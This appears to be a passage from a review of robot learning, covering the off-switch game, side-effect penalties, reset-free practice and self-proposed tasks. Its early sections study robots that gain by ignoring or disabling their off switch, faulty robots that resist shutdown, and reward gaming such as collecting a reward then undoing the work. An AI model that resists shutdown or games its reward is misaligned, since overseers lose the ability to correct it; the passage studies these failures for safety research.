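Uncertainty about its goal can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot plans to pull a drawer. It estimates a 90% chance that this is worth 1 to the owner and a 10% chance that it is worth −5, perhaps because of glasses that the robot can't see. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the owner knows about the glasses and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9, because the owner prevents the loss. In general, the advantage of waiting is

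Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the owner, and π(U) is the probability that the owner lets it go ahead. If the owner never makes mistakes, Δ cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real owners make mistakes. The paper models them with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. In the drawer example, waiting is worth 0.65 when β = 1, which is still more than acting at once. When β = 5, waiting is worth only 0.36, so the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Ignoring the owner is sometimes right, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

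The same comparison can tell a robot when to ask a question. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks when

H(g) > C·log(n)

H(g) is the robot's uncertainty about the person's goal, n is the number of plausible goals, and C is the cost of interrupting. With three equally likely drawers and C = 0.5, the robot's uncertainty is log 3, twice the threshold of 0.5 × log 3, so it asks. If it is 90% sure of one drawer and gives the other two 5% each, its uncertainty falls to 0.36 × log 3, which is below the threshold, so it goes ahead.

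### Limiting the damage

The methods above try to work out what the reward omitted. Another approach limits how much harm an omission can cause. As mentioned earlier, Knox and colleagues object that a penalty on impact would count an open drawer as damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, largely avoid this by penalising the loss of future options. At each step the robot receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty d is

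d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can still reach state x from s and 0 if it can't. The sum runs over all |S| possible states.

Suppose a drawer is open or closed and holds three glasses, each intact or broken, which makes 16 possible states. Opening the drawer has no penalty, because the robot can close it again. Breaking one glass puts 8 of the 16 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts 14 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. A simpler rule based only on whether the robot can undo its action would penalise one broken glass as heavily as three.

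The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting scene, the robot has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a diner couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and look ahead to catch delayed effects.

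Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of extra goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises any change in how well the robot could achieve those goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the return the robot could expect on goal i after taking the action or doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

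The extra goals can be random. On small grid maps, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck. A broken vase or a blocked path interferes with many goals, so a few random ones can be enough to detect it. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test because it did not account for the delayed effect of disabling the switch. When the penalty was too strong, the robot never finished its task.

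*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random goal could be enough in larger simulations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often it violates a limit. A kitchen is still difficult for these methods because thirty objects that can each be intact or broken already have over a billion combinations, and a robot would have to estimate which combinations it could still reach. It would also need to recognise breakage from its camera.

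Hard limits are simpler. *PriorVLA* (2026) checks the workspace boundaries, the speed limits and access to an emergency stop before its trials on real robots. ENPIRE's safety limits work similarly. A force limit could have prevented the simulated itch-scratching robot from pressing on a patient with 3 kilonewtons. But no limit on speed, force or position would stop a robot from gently opening the wrong drawer. Krakovna and colleagues add that fixed rules work when designers know exactly what to avoid and are too rigid otherwise. For example, a ban on irreversible changes would prevent a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette.

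### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot that reasons about its own errors can make errors in that reasoning. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how such errors can remove the benefit of an off switch. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. A programming error in 10% of robots reverses a sign, so a faulty robot calculates the values as 2 and 54. The robot is uncertain which case applies, but it calculates a positive value for both, so an instruction to stop gives it no reason to stop.

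A faulty robot meets the −50 case 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so using the robot has a negative expected value whatever the person does. If engineers instead program the robot to obey every shutdown instruction, the person can get 0.9 on average by choosing a safe action worth 1 and stopping the robot when it is faulty. This protection still fails if the robot can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Carey argues for a small, separately checked shutdown mechanism that works even when the reward and the prior beliefs are wrong.

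In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a milder version of the problem in simulation. Their robot received orders, inferred what the person cared about and then decided whether to obey. When its model of the person was correct and the person sometimes gave poor orders, it eventually did better than a robot that always obeyed. When the model lacked something the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the always-obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did little harm.

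For a household robot, this favours a model with too many considerations over one with too few. A robot whose model has no term for glasses would treat an order to leave the drawer shut as a mistake. Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their experiment, and checks how often its own inference from a single order would have led it to obey that order. If the model is correct, the robot should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot then keeps obeying. In simulation, the test recovered much of the loss from missing features.

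That test relies on people giving orders that make sense for at least one goal in the robot's model, and it can't identify what the model is missing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a robot also needs the right discount factor and the right model of its environment to be sure of learning a reward whose best policies are exactly the correct ones. Small errors in either will presumably lead to similar policies, so this result is less worrying in practice than a missing feature.

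### Tests on real robots

The experiments above on inverse reward design, separate and assisted design, side-effect penalties and obedience all took place in simulation. A few small studies from 2025 and 2026 tested related ideas on real robots, and most of them examined how a robot asks for or interprets help.

In *CRED* (2026), 25 people each compared six pairs of robot paths per task, in environments the system had designed to make the comparisons informative. The researchers then ran the resulting rewards on physical robots. They measured accuracy against a reward implied by their instructions to participants, so the study did not test whether the method finds preferences people already hold.

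In *REALM*, Hagenow and Shah (2025) estimate which kind of human help would most reduce a robot's uncertainty about what to do next. Their user study with a robot indicated that people could help it complete tasks with little feedback. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) includes a system for real hardware that turns an ambiguous instruction into a question listing the available options.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a cooking robot that begins with steps common to most recipes and waits for its partner's choices to reveal the dish. Alternative methods needed seven or eight more steps than this robot, but there were only two case studies, and one of the researchers played the partner. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) reports a system that helped a human worker without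 explicit instructions, and notes that a gap remains between such methods and their use on real robots. *CLARA* (November 2026) found that clarifying questions helped vision-language models carry out vague commands, but left real-world robot operation to future work.

### The price of a question

Every question a robot asks takes some of the human time that autonomy is supposed to save. In the earlier example of 100 homes, the robots make two million practice attempts. If each attempt prompted one question that took 10 seconds to answer, people would spend about 5,600 hours on the answers, five times as long as they would need to judge every attempt. One question per 100 attempts would take 56 hours, which is practical if the robots ask about the right things.

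In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot ask about whatever the person's earlier teaching covered poorly, such as glasses when it was taught only with empty drawers. When the robot could ask only a few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better in simulation than a standard way of choosing them. In a user study, telling people what each question was about improved the results further. Wording also matters, because questions that people find hard to answer can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026, *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*).

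A robot that practises overnight has nobody to ask when it is unsure whether it should open a drawer. It can leave the drawer shut until morning, but then it gets no practice at opening it.

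## How can a robot keep practising when nobody resets the scene?

When the robot practising overnight opens the drawer, nobody is there to close it, so the robot has to close it before trying again. It may also have to retrieve a spoon that fell out, and it must not knock a glass off the counter, because it can't repair a broken glass. Each of these requirements needs an objective and a way to check the result. In the earlier example of 100 homes with 20 tasks each, adding just one "undo" goal per task raises the number of goals from 2,000 to 4,000.

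The extra goals can be harder than the original ones. A reward for restoring the scene has to account for a spoon on the floor, which doesn't matter when the goal is only to open the drawer. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reset is itself a sequence of robot tasks, which may be harder than the task the robot is meant to learn. A robot that practises screwing on a bottle cap must also learn to unscrew it. A robot that practises cutting food can't undo its work, so something else has to bring it more food.

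### Why an open drawer ends the practice

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step when the drawer is at least 20 centimetres open, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no resets. Once the drawer is open, leaving it open forever gives a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Closing and reopening it would take perhaps 40 steps without reward, lowering the return to 0.99⁴⁰ × 100, or about 67. The best policy is therefore to open the drawer once and stop.

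Giving the reward only when the drawer passes the 20-centimetre mark doesn't solve the problem, because the robot could push the drawer back and forth across the mark and collect a reward of 1 on every second step, for a return of about 50. Closing the drawer fully and reopening it every 40 steps would give about 3.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, observed this in a simulated game where a learner swings a ball on a string into a cup. The reward was 1 whenever the ball was in the cup. A learner that was never reset kept the ball in the cup after catching it and failed to learn to catch it from below. Every movement in this game is reversible, so the failure came from the objective, not from damage. The simulated door described earlier is a similar case.

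A lack of resets is mainly a problem for tasks with an end point. Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to swim to a target, with resets as rare as one every 200,000 steps. Both did worse as resets became rarer. Changing how the algorithm updated its value estimates fixed this for the cheetah, which can always run further, but not for the fish, which has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again.

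### A goal for undoing the task

Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy, the *reset policy*, with its own reward. In the ball game, this reward rises as the ball gets closer to hanging still below the cup. The two policies take turns, so the first one keeps getting new chances to catch the ball.

The reset policy also helps prevent accidents. If its reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its value function estimates the probability that the robot can still restore the scene. Before each action a in situation s, the program checks whether

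Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Q_reset is the estimated value of resetting after that action, and Q_min is a threshold that the designer chooses. If Q_reset is below Q_min, the program makes an *early abort*: it blocks the action and gives control to the reset policy. Suppose Q_reset is 0.95 for a slow pull on the drawer and 0.3 for a yank that might derail it. With a threshold of 0.5, the program allows the pull and blocks the yank, although the drawer reward does not distinguish them. The goal of undoing the task therefore makes the robot somewhat more cautious than the task reward alone would, much like the penalties on lost options in the previous section.

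In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to eventually earn the same reward. For a simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. But the robot can't learn that a situation is irreversible until it has needed rescuing from that situation or a similar one. The method also treats all rescues as equally bad, though Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

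These experiments used the simulator's exact measurements to decide whether a reset had worked. A real robot has to judge this from its sensors, so the reset needs its own success detector. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that after an unnoticed failed reset, the next attempt starts from the wrong scene and enters the training data under the wrong label. If the task is to open a drawer, for example, a drawer left open would count as an instant success. According to the survey, a system called Zero2Skill has a VLM compare a new image with a written description of the reset scene. If they don't match, Zero2Skill retries the reset before calling an operator. ENPIRE's coding agents write and test reset routines before training starts.

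An undo policy does not always make a task learnable. In Sharma and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, no method with rare resets succeeded more than 2% of the time at inserting a simulated peg, while a learner with regular resets succeeded every time. Without resets, the peg tended to get stuck around the box that held the hole.

*Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) made more progress with MEDAL++, a method also tested on a real arm. For each task, a person gives 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it. One classifier learns to recognise success from the last frames of the task demonstrations. A second classifier provides the reward for undoing. Its examples of success include all the earlier frames of the task demonstrations, so the undo policy aims for states all along the route to the goal instead of a single starting position. With the drawer, it might leave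 the drawer shut, ajar, or shut with the gripper beside the handle, and the next attempt would begin from there.

These are the success rates in 50 trials, using the best version of each policy from its training:

| Task | Imitating the demonstrations | After practice with MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube from demonstrated positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube from other positions | 8% | 82% |
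| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The second row shows an advantage of practising without regular resets. The robot encounters many more starting positions than a person would set up, and learns to handle them. The same was true in the 2021 benchmark, for a simulated gripper moving a mug. When tests began from unusual positions, performance fell by 37% for the policy trained with regular resets, but by 2% and 14% for two policies trained with few resets.

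### Tasks that set each other up

A robot that is learning several tasks may not need a separate undo policy for each. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, taught a four-fingered hand on an arm to turn an object in its palm. The hand often dropped the object, and each drop became a chance to practise picking it up. A short list of rules chose what to practise next:

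1. If the object is lifted and the palm faces up, turn the object.
2. If the object is lifted but the palm doesn't face up, flip the hand over.
3. If the object is on the table and off centre, move it to the centre. If the robot has just tried that and failed, disturb the object instead.
4. If the object is on the table and centred, lift it.

The robot spent most of its early practice centring the object. As it improved at each task, it reached the next one more often, and it eventually turned the object successfully about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall and succeeded about 60% of the time. Removing the pipe was one of the tasks, so the robot could start again. In a simpler simulated version, a gripper picked up an object, put it in a drawer and pulled the drawer open, which set up the next round.

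This method reduces the need for resets by adding goals. Gupta and colleagues wrote separate rewards for centring, lifting, flipping and turning. The flipping reward deducted 50 points while the object was less than 10 centimetres above the table, and added 10 when it was higher and the wrist was close to the target angle. The team also wrote the rules for choosing tasks. Both the rewards and the rules relied on motion capture, which a home lacks.

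Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, made the extra goals easier to specify. Their Spot robots, which have four legs and an arm, moved a chair back and forth between two distant targets in a pen of about 6 by 5 metres. The reward depended on the chair's distance from the current target. Vision models found the chair in the camera image from a text prompt, and a depth camera measured its position. Reversing the task therefore required a second target but no new reward function.

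This works when a task looks much the same in both directions. In another task, a robot swept a paper bag into a marked area with a broom, and a second robot had to pick the bag up and drop it near where it started. The robots averaged about 80% success over four tasks. Without the alternating goals and a routine that took the robot to the object first, they made no meaningful progress, even over long periods.

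### Learning while tidying a room

Some jobs provide new situations as the robot works. After a robot picks one sock off the floor, it can practise on the objects that remain. In *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation*, Sun and colleagues (2021) used such a job for a robot called ReLMM, which learned to drive around a room and pick things up.

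ReLMM needed goals for grasping and for driving. The robot practised grasping first, and its grasping module then provided the reward for driving, so the robot was rewarded for driving to places where it could pick something up. After the initial grasping practice, it learned both skills together in around 40 hours.

Orbik, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in an article with the same title that the module also estimates how uncertain it is about a grasp, which lets the robot skip areas without graspable objects. When the robot fails to grasp something within reach, the module can still indicate that an object was there, so driving to that spot doesn't count as a mistake.

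The team compared ReLMM with a hand-written controller that headed for the nearest object it detected. The controller did well with balled-up white socks on a plain floor, but it detected a white pattern on a carpet as an object. The learned policy eventually collected objects faster. The policy's driving reward depends on the grasping module, so if the module wrongly classed a carpet pattern as graspable, the robot would learn to drive to the pattern.

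### Choosing the next task from the scene

FIND, the system in *Find Something You Can't Do* (September 2026), makes no attempt to restore a particular scene. The paper argues that a robot able to reset any scene may already have much of the general skill it is supposed to learn. FIND instead works out which tasks the current scene allows. Each round has five steps:

1. A VLM looks at the scene and identifies which tasks on a fixed list are possible.
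2. The program picks one of those tasks at random, favouring tasks that the robot has recently failed.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The VLM compares an image from before the attempt with one from after it, and answers whether the task succeeded.
5. The answer becomes the robot's reward, and the program also adds it to the task's record for use in step 2.

For each task i, the program calculates p̂ᵢ, the share of the last 20 attempts that succeeded. At first, these are attempts by the robot's original policy. The task's weight is

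wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − p̂ᵢ)

where ε is a small minimum that keeps well-learned tasks in the rotation, so that the program can notice if the robot gets worse at them. The probability of choosing task i is

P(i) = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

where the sum covers only the tasks that are possible in the current scene. All other tasks have a probability of zero.

Suppose the drawer is closed, a cube is in the bowl and a mug hangs on its stand:

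| Possible task | Recent success | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Take the mug off the stand | 70% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Take the cube out of the bowl | 90% | 0.1 | 10% |

If the robot opens the drawer, it can no longer practise opening it but can practise closing it. The robot has succeeded in 80% of its recent attempts at closing the drawer, so that task has a weight of 0.2. The three weights now add up to 0.6, so the next task has a 50% chance of being the mug, a 33% chance of being the drawer and a 17% chance of being the cube.

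The robot's policy is π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that stays fixed during practice. A smaller network learns corrections to the robot's movements, and the robot uses a correction only when a value function predicts that the corrected movement will do better than the original.

The team ran the full training five times on a real arm with eight tasks. People judged 20 test attempts per task at each evaluation, and average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. Removing either the weighting towards failed tasks or the value function's check on corrections made the improvement much smaller.

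Before training, the team compared five VLMs with human labels on 100 pairs of images. GPT-5.6 Terra, the OpenAI model they chose, agreed with the labels on all 100, and the others agreed on 95 to 98. GPT-5.6 Terra also correctly identified which tasks were possible in 96 of 100 scenes. The paper doesn't say whether the four errors were possible tasks the model missed or impossible ones it proposed.

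The VLM's perfect score on 100 pairs doesn't rule out occasional mistakes. A model with a 3% error rate would misjudge about 14 of 456 attempts, yet it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 pairs right. The success rate that the VLM recorded for recent practice attempts ended at 70.4%, close to the 71.9% that people measured in separate tests. This makes large-scale reward hacking unlikely, but two still images can't show whether the robot yanked the drawer.

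FIND also uses the judge's verdict both as a reward and to choose which tasks to practise. Suppose the robot really succeeds at a task 30% of the time, but the judge accepts half of its failures. Its recorded success rate is then 65%, and the task's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The robot gets rewards for failing and practises the task less than it should.

### What FIND takes for granted

People wrote the list of tasks and the rules for which scenes allow each one. They also provided 50 demonstrations per task, so the robot already succeeded in more than half of its attempts before practice began. FIND refines skills that partly work and is not designed to discover new ones.

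The eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. FIND still needs the undo goals described at the start of this section, but it treats them as tasks worth learning in their own right. Each goal is a sentence, so writing twice as many takes the owner little effort. Most of the extra work comes from the demonstrations.

The list has no tasks for recovering from accidents. The paper reports one typical run in detail, with 456 attempts in six hours. People had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 the objects were hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. Most of these situations were rare in the training data. An owner could add "turn the mug upright" to the list in seconds, but the robot would also need some ability to do it.

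### When the room and the robot change

Over days or weeks of practice, the robot and its surroundings change while the reward function stays the same. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory switched off automatically for part of the night, so the robots recorded very dark images. Worn gripper fingers lowered one grasping policy's performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps. A walking policy can stop working after a few weeks as the robot's hardware changes.

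Such changes can also alter what a reward measures. If the lights had gone out between the two pictures that the bin-grasping robots compared, the change in brightness could have made a failed grasp count as a success. Worn fingers would close further around the same object, so a test based on how far they close could start to miss thin objects.

A classifier that keeps learning can also learn the wrong cue. If all the examples of success come from daytime and the robot practises at night, the classifier may learn that darkness means failure and give little reward even when the drawer is open. FIND should be less sensitive to gradual changes, because it pairs images taken only a short time apart.

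When a robot's recorded success rate falls, its skill may have declined or its judge may have become less accurate. FIND's weighting would assign more practice in either case. FIND's record of 20 attempts per task is also too short to reveal small changes. If the true success rate is 70%, chance alone typically moves the recorded rate by about 10 percentage points. At FIND's pace of 76 attempts an hour, a robot would make 800 attempts in less than 11 hours, so wear could matter within a day or two.

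Ibarz and colleagues recommend checking samples of the recorded data and training on it early to find problems. They also note that running robots around the clock exposes them to more kinds of lighting, which makes their policies more robust. To check a fixed reward model, a person could keep some labelled recordings from different times of day and add new ones regularly. A drop in accuracy on the new recordings would show that the model had become less reliable, even if the robot's behaviour had not changed.

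### Counting interventions

Researchers often measure autonomy by how rarely people have to help. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for training VLAs without episodes, counts resets for this purpose, and notes that existing methods for improving VLAs by trial and error assume episodes. These are the figures for four systems that practised on real robots:

| System | Practice time | Human help during practice |
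|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | About 60 hours for turning an object and 25 for inserting a pipe | None |
| ReLMM | About 40 hours, after the first grasping practice | None reported |
| MEDAL++ | 10 to 30 hours per task | Resets during the first half hour, then about one an hour |
| FIND | 6 hours in the run reported in detail | One intervention every 12 minutes |

The number of interventions depends heavily on what can go wrong in the scene, so it is a fair measure only between systems that practise the same tasks in the same place. FIND, the newest system, needed the most frequent help, but its robot worked with two loose cubes, a bowl, a mug and a drawer. Gupta and colleagues' robot handled one object at a time and had a task for returning it to the centre of the table.

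A robot can also waste time while needing few human interventions, and one that never moves needs none. Eysenbach and colleagues let their simulated robot try several times to reset the scene before it called for a person. In the pushing task, going from one try to four cut the number of calls by a factor of 2.5, but it also reduced the final reward by up to a quarter, since a stuck robot learns nothing while it keeps trying. Telrandhe and Sharma add that earlier work on autonomous practice counts human interventions but ignores the robot time and wear involved in each attempt when selecting what to practise next.

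In the earlier example of 100 homes, each robot makes 20,000 practice attempts. At FIND's rates, that would take about 263 hours and require about 1,300 interventions per home. If each intervention took 10 seconds, people would spend about 370 hours on them across all the homes, compared with 5,600 hours if they reset the scene after every attempt. But someone would have to be in each home whenever its robot practised. The longest stretch without help in FIND's six-hour run was 48 minutes, so a robot like this could not yet practise through the night while the household slept.

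## Who chooses the tasks when a robot is to learn many skills?

FIND, the system that practised whatever the current scene allowed, drew on eight tasks that people had listed. A household robot would need a far longer list, and each new task needs its own way of telling success from failure. Ibarz and colleagues point out that specifying a reward is a major challenge even for one task, "let alone for tens or hundreds of tasks". Training one network on many tasks can save practice time, but the usual methods require somebody to supply the tasks and their rewards beforehand.

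### What N rewards cost

If people build a reward for each of N tasks and each takes h hours, the total is N × h. A reward model that takes instructions in plain language changes the sum to

F + N × (w + c)

Here F is the one-off cost of training the model, w is the time to write an instruction, and c is the time to check that the model evaluates the new task correctly. A manufacturer can spread F over every robot it sells, so c matters most.

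The earlier example of 100 homes with 20 tasks each gives N = 2,000. Writing a reward takes an expert about an hour. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) labelled about 5,000 images per task to train a success detector, which would take 2.8 hours at 2 seconds per image. A person checking a reward model can judge and reset a batch of attempts at 12 seconds per attempt.

| Method | Per task | 2,000 tasks |
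|---|---|---|
| Write a reward by hand | 1 hour | 2,000 hours |
| Label 5,000 images | 2.8 hours | 5,600 hours |
| Type an instruction, with no check | 10 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Type an instruction and check 100 attempts | 20 minutes | 670 hours |
| Type an instruction and check 512 attempts | 1.7 hours | 3,400 hours |

How much time a general reward model saves depends on how thoroughly it is checked. Checking 100 attempts per task keeps about two thirds of the saving, while checking 512 takes longer than writing the rewards by hand. But the 100-attempt check is weak, with a 37% chance of missing an error that affects one attempt in 100. Checking each task once for all homes would cut the work a hundredfold, but the accuracy of general reward models varies a good deal between settings. If the robot makes up its own tasks, nobody can check the model on them in advance.

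### People list the tasks

In MT-Opt, seven robot arms learned 12 tasks that people had chosen, such as lifting a carrot or placing food in one section of a divided plate. One network judged every attempt at every task from its final image. To train it, users showed the camera examples of success and of near misses, such as food beside the plate. They kept labelling images as the robots reached situations that the network misjudged.

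The shared detector let one attempt count towards several tasks. If a robot reaches for the carrot and lifts a sausage, the detector can record a failure for the carrot task and a success for the sausage task. This helped most with tasks that had little data of their own. A policy trained only to lift the sausage, using every recorded success, succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task policy, which also learned from failures on other tasks, lifted the sausage 39% of the time.

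Later tasks also took less practice. The team added lifting a cloth and covering an object with it, and trained a new detector for them. After less than a day of practice on seven robots, success reached 70% for lifting and 44% for covering. Policies trained on these two tasks without the earlier data reached 33% and 5%. With further practice, the full system reached 92% and 79%.

Google Research's *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reports that the first 12 tasks took 9,600 robot hours over 57 days, and that people labelled roughly 60,000 images. The final policy averaged 58% success.

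### The robot invents its own goals

Another approach removes the list. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots with no task reward at all. Their method, DIAYN, gives the policy a skill number z, drawn at random at the start of each episode. A classifier q then tries to work out z from the states s that the robot visits. Training maximises

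I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H is entropy, as in the questions a robot might ask a designer. On the right, the first term favours using all the skills. The second favours states that reveal which skill is running, and the third favours varied actions within each skill. The reward for a state is

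r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z. With four equally likely skills, a state that the classifier can't place earns log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0. A state that it places with certainty earns log 1 − log 0.25, or 1.39.

The robot can earn that maximum by holding its gripper in a different corner of the kitchen for each skill, and opening the drawer would earn no more. Skills can also be distinguishable in far more ways than they can be useful. For example, an arm with seven joints, each with ten recognisable positions, has ten million distinct postures in which it touches nothing. A designer can limit the classifier's input to the drawer's position, so that the skills have to differ in what they do to the drawer, but then a person has again chosen what matters.

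Goal images give self-chosen practice a more usable form. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained a network to compress camera images into a few numbers and to generate new images from such numbers. Their method, RIG, generates an image g, treats it as the goal, and rewards the robot for getting close to it:

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

where e is the compressed form of an image. After practice, a person can supply a real photograph as the goal.

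RIG generates goals that resemble what the robot has usually seen. If the drawer is closed in 99% of its images, only about 1% of its goals will show an open drawer. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by weighting each stored image by p(s)^α, where p(s) is how common such images are and α lies between −1 and 0. With α = −0.5, the share of goals showing an open drawer rises from 1% to 9%. If the robot reaches those goals, open drawers appear in 9% of its new images and 24% of the next round's goals. With this method, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images without a hand-written reward.

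However, rare images may not show anything useful. A spoon on the floor, a new shadow and a broken glass all produce unfamiliar images, and the formula treats these the same as an image of an open drawer. In their 2020 review, Ibarz and colleagues wrote that methods for deriving goals or skills without supervision had not yet shown significant success in the real world.

### A language model proposes the tasks

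Language models have read a great deal about what people do in kitchens, so their proposals should be more useful than random images. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, tested this with 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. Each robot drove to a group of objects, and then:

1. A VLM described the scene and named five objects in it.
2. A language model proposed tasks, following written rules about safety and the robot's abilities.
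3. A second prompt had a language model reject unsuitable tasks and match the others to a means of control.
4. The program picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

The system was good at proposing tasks, but the robots failed at most of them. They made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions, though a hand-written picking program made 95% of these attempts and succeeded in only 21% of them. People steering robots by remote control succeeded in 82% of theirs. RT-2, the learned policy, succeeded in 4.7% of 936 attempts, so the team used it less. After the researchers trained another policy on the data, it picked objects up from unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and succeeded at wiping in 3 of 10, up from 1.

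The proposals also needed filtering. In a sample of 259, the team judged 31 unsuitable. The language model rejected 17 of those, and the people controlling the robots remotely refused the other 14. One person supervised three to five mobile robots.

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, closed more of the loop with a system called SOAR. They had planned to let a VLM propose anything, but it suggested tasks such as opening a microwave that the arm couldn't reach. They therefore chose the objects and wrote 36 tasks for ten tabletop scenes, and the VLM only identified which ones were possible at each moment. The program then chose

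the task with the largest √[log(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where n is the number of attempts at that task and N the total for all the tasks that are currently possible. Since N is the same for each candidate, the formula picks the task that the robot has tried least.

A VLM also judged the results. On 546 attempts that people had labelled, it accepted every success, but 37% of the attempts it accepted were failures. SOAR tolerates these errors because its policy learns to reach images rather than follow instructions. An image-editing model turns "open the drawer" into a picture of the next stage, and the policy moves the robot towards the scene shown. In training, the program replaces the generated picture with an image of a scene that the robot reached later in the same attempt. An attempt that leaves the drawer shut therefore teaches the policy how to reach the scene it ended in, without teaching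 it that a shut drawer counts as open.

Average success rose from 28% to 57%. Most of the objects were not in the original training data, but the tasks were familiar, such as putting things in bowls, taking them out, and opening and closing a drawer.

Zhao, Weber and Wermter (2024), in *Agentic Skill Discovery*, argue that a robot can't learn every skill by recombining the ones it has. For example, combining skills that don't involve grasping will never produce grasping. Their system starts with no skills. A language model proposes a task from a description of the scene and the robot, then writes candidate reward functions and success tests for it. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy. They report that a separate vision-language model checks the learned behaviour, in case the language model has written both a bad reward and a matching bad test. Accepted skills join the library, which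 lets the language model propose harder tasks.

### More recent task proposers

Work from 2026 has focused on building reusable skills. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and repairs robot control programs and saves the useful parts in a library. According to NVIDIA's project page, success on long tasks rises as the library grows, and the team also took skills found in simulation and tried them on real robots. The system runs in an open-ended loop, but people defined the benchmark tasks used in these tests, including one set of 160.

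In *InSight* (2026), a VLM identifies which basic movement a robot's policy lacks, the robot practises it, and the system retrains the policy to include it. Without any human demonstration of the target skills, the system reached up to 96% success on tasks such as pouring, and 80% on a task that chained 14 movements. This is good evidence that a robot can add a missing movement without being shown it. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) selects tasks from an existing dataset and rebuilds related ones in simulation for practice, so its choices start from tasks that people have already recorded.

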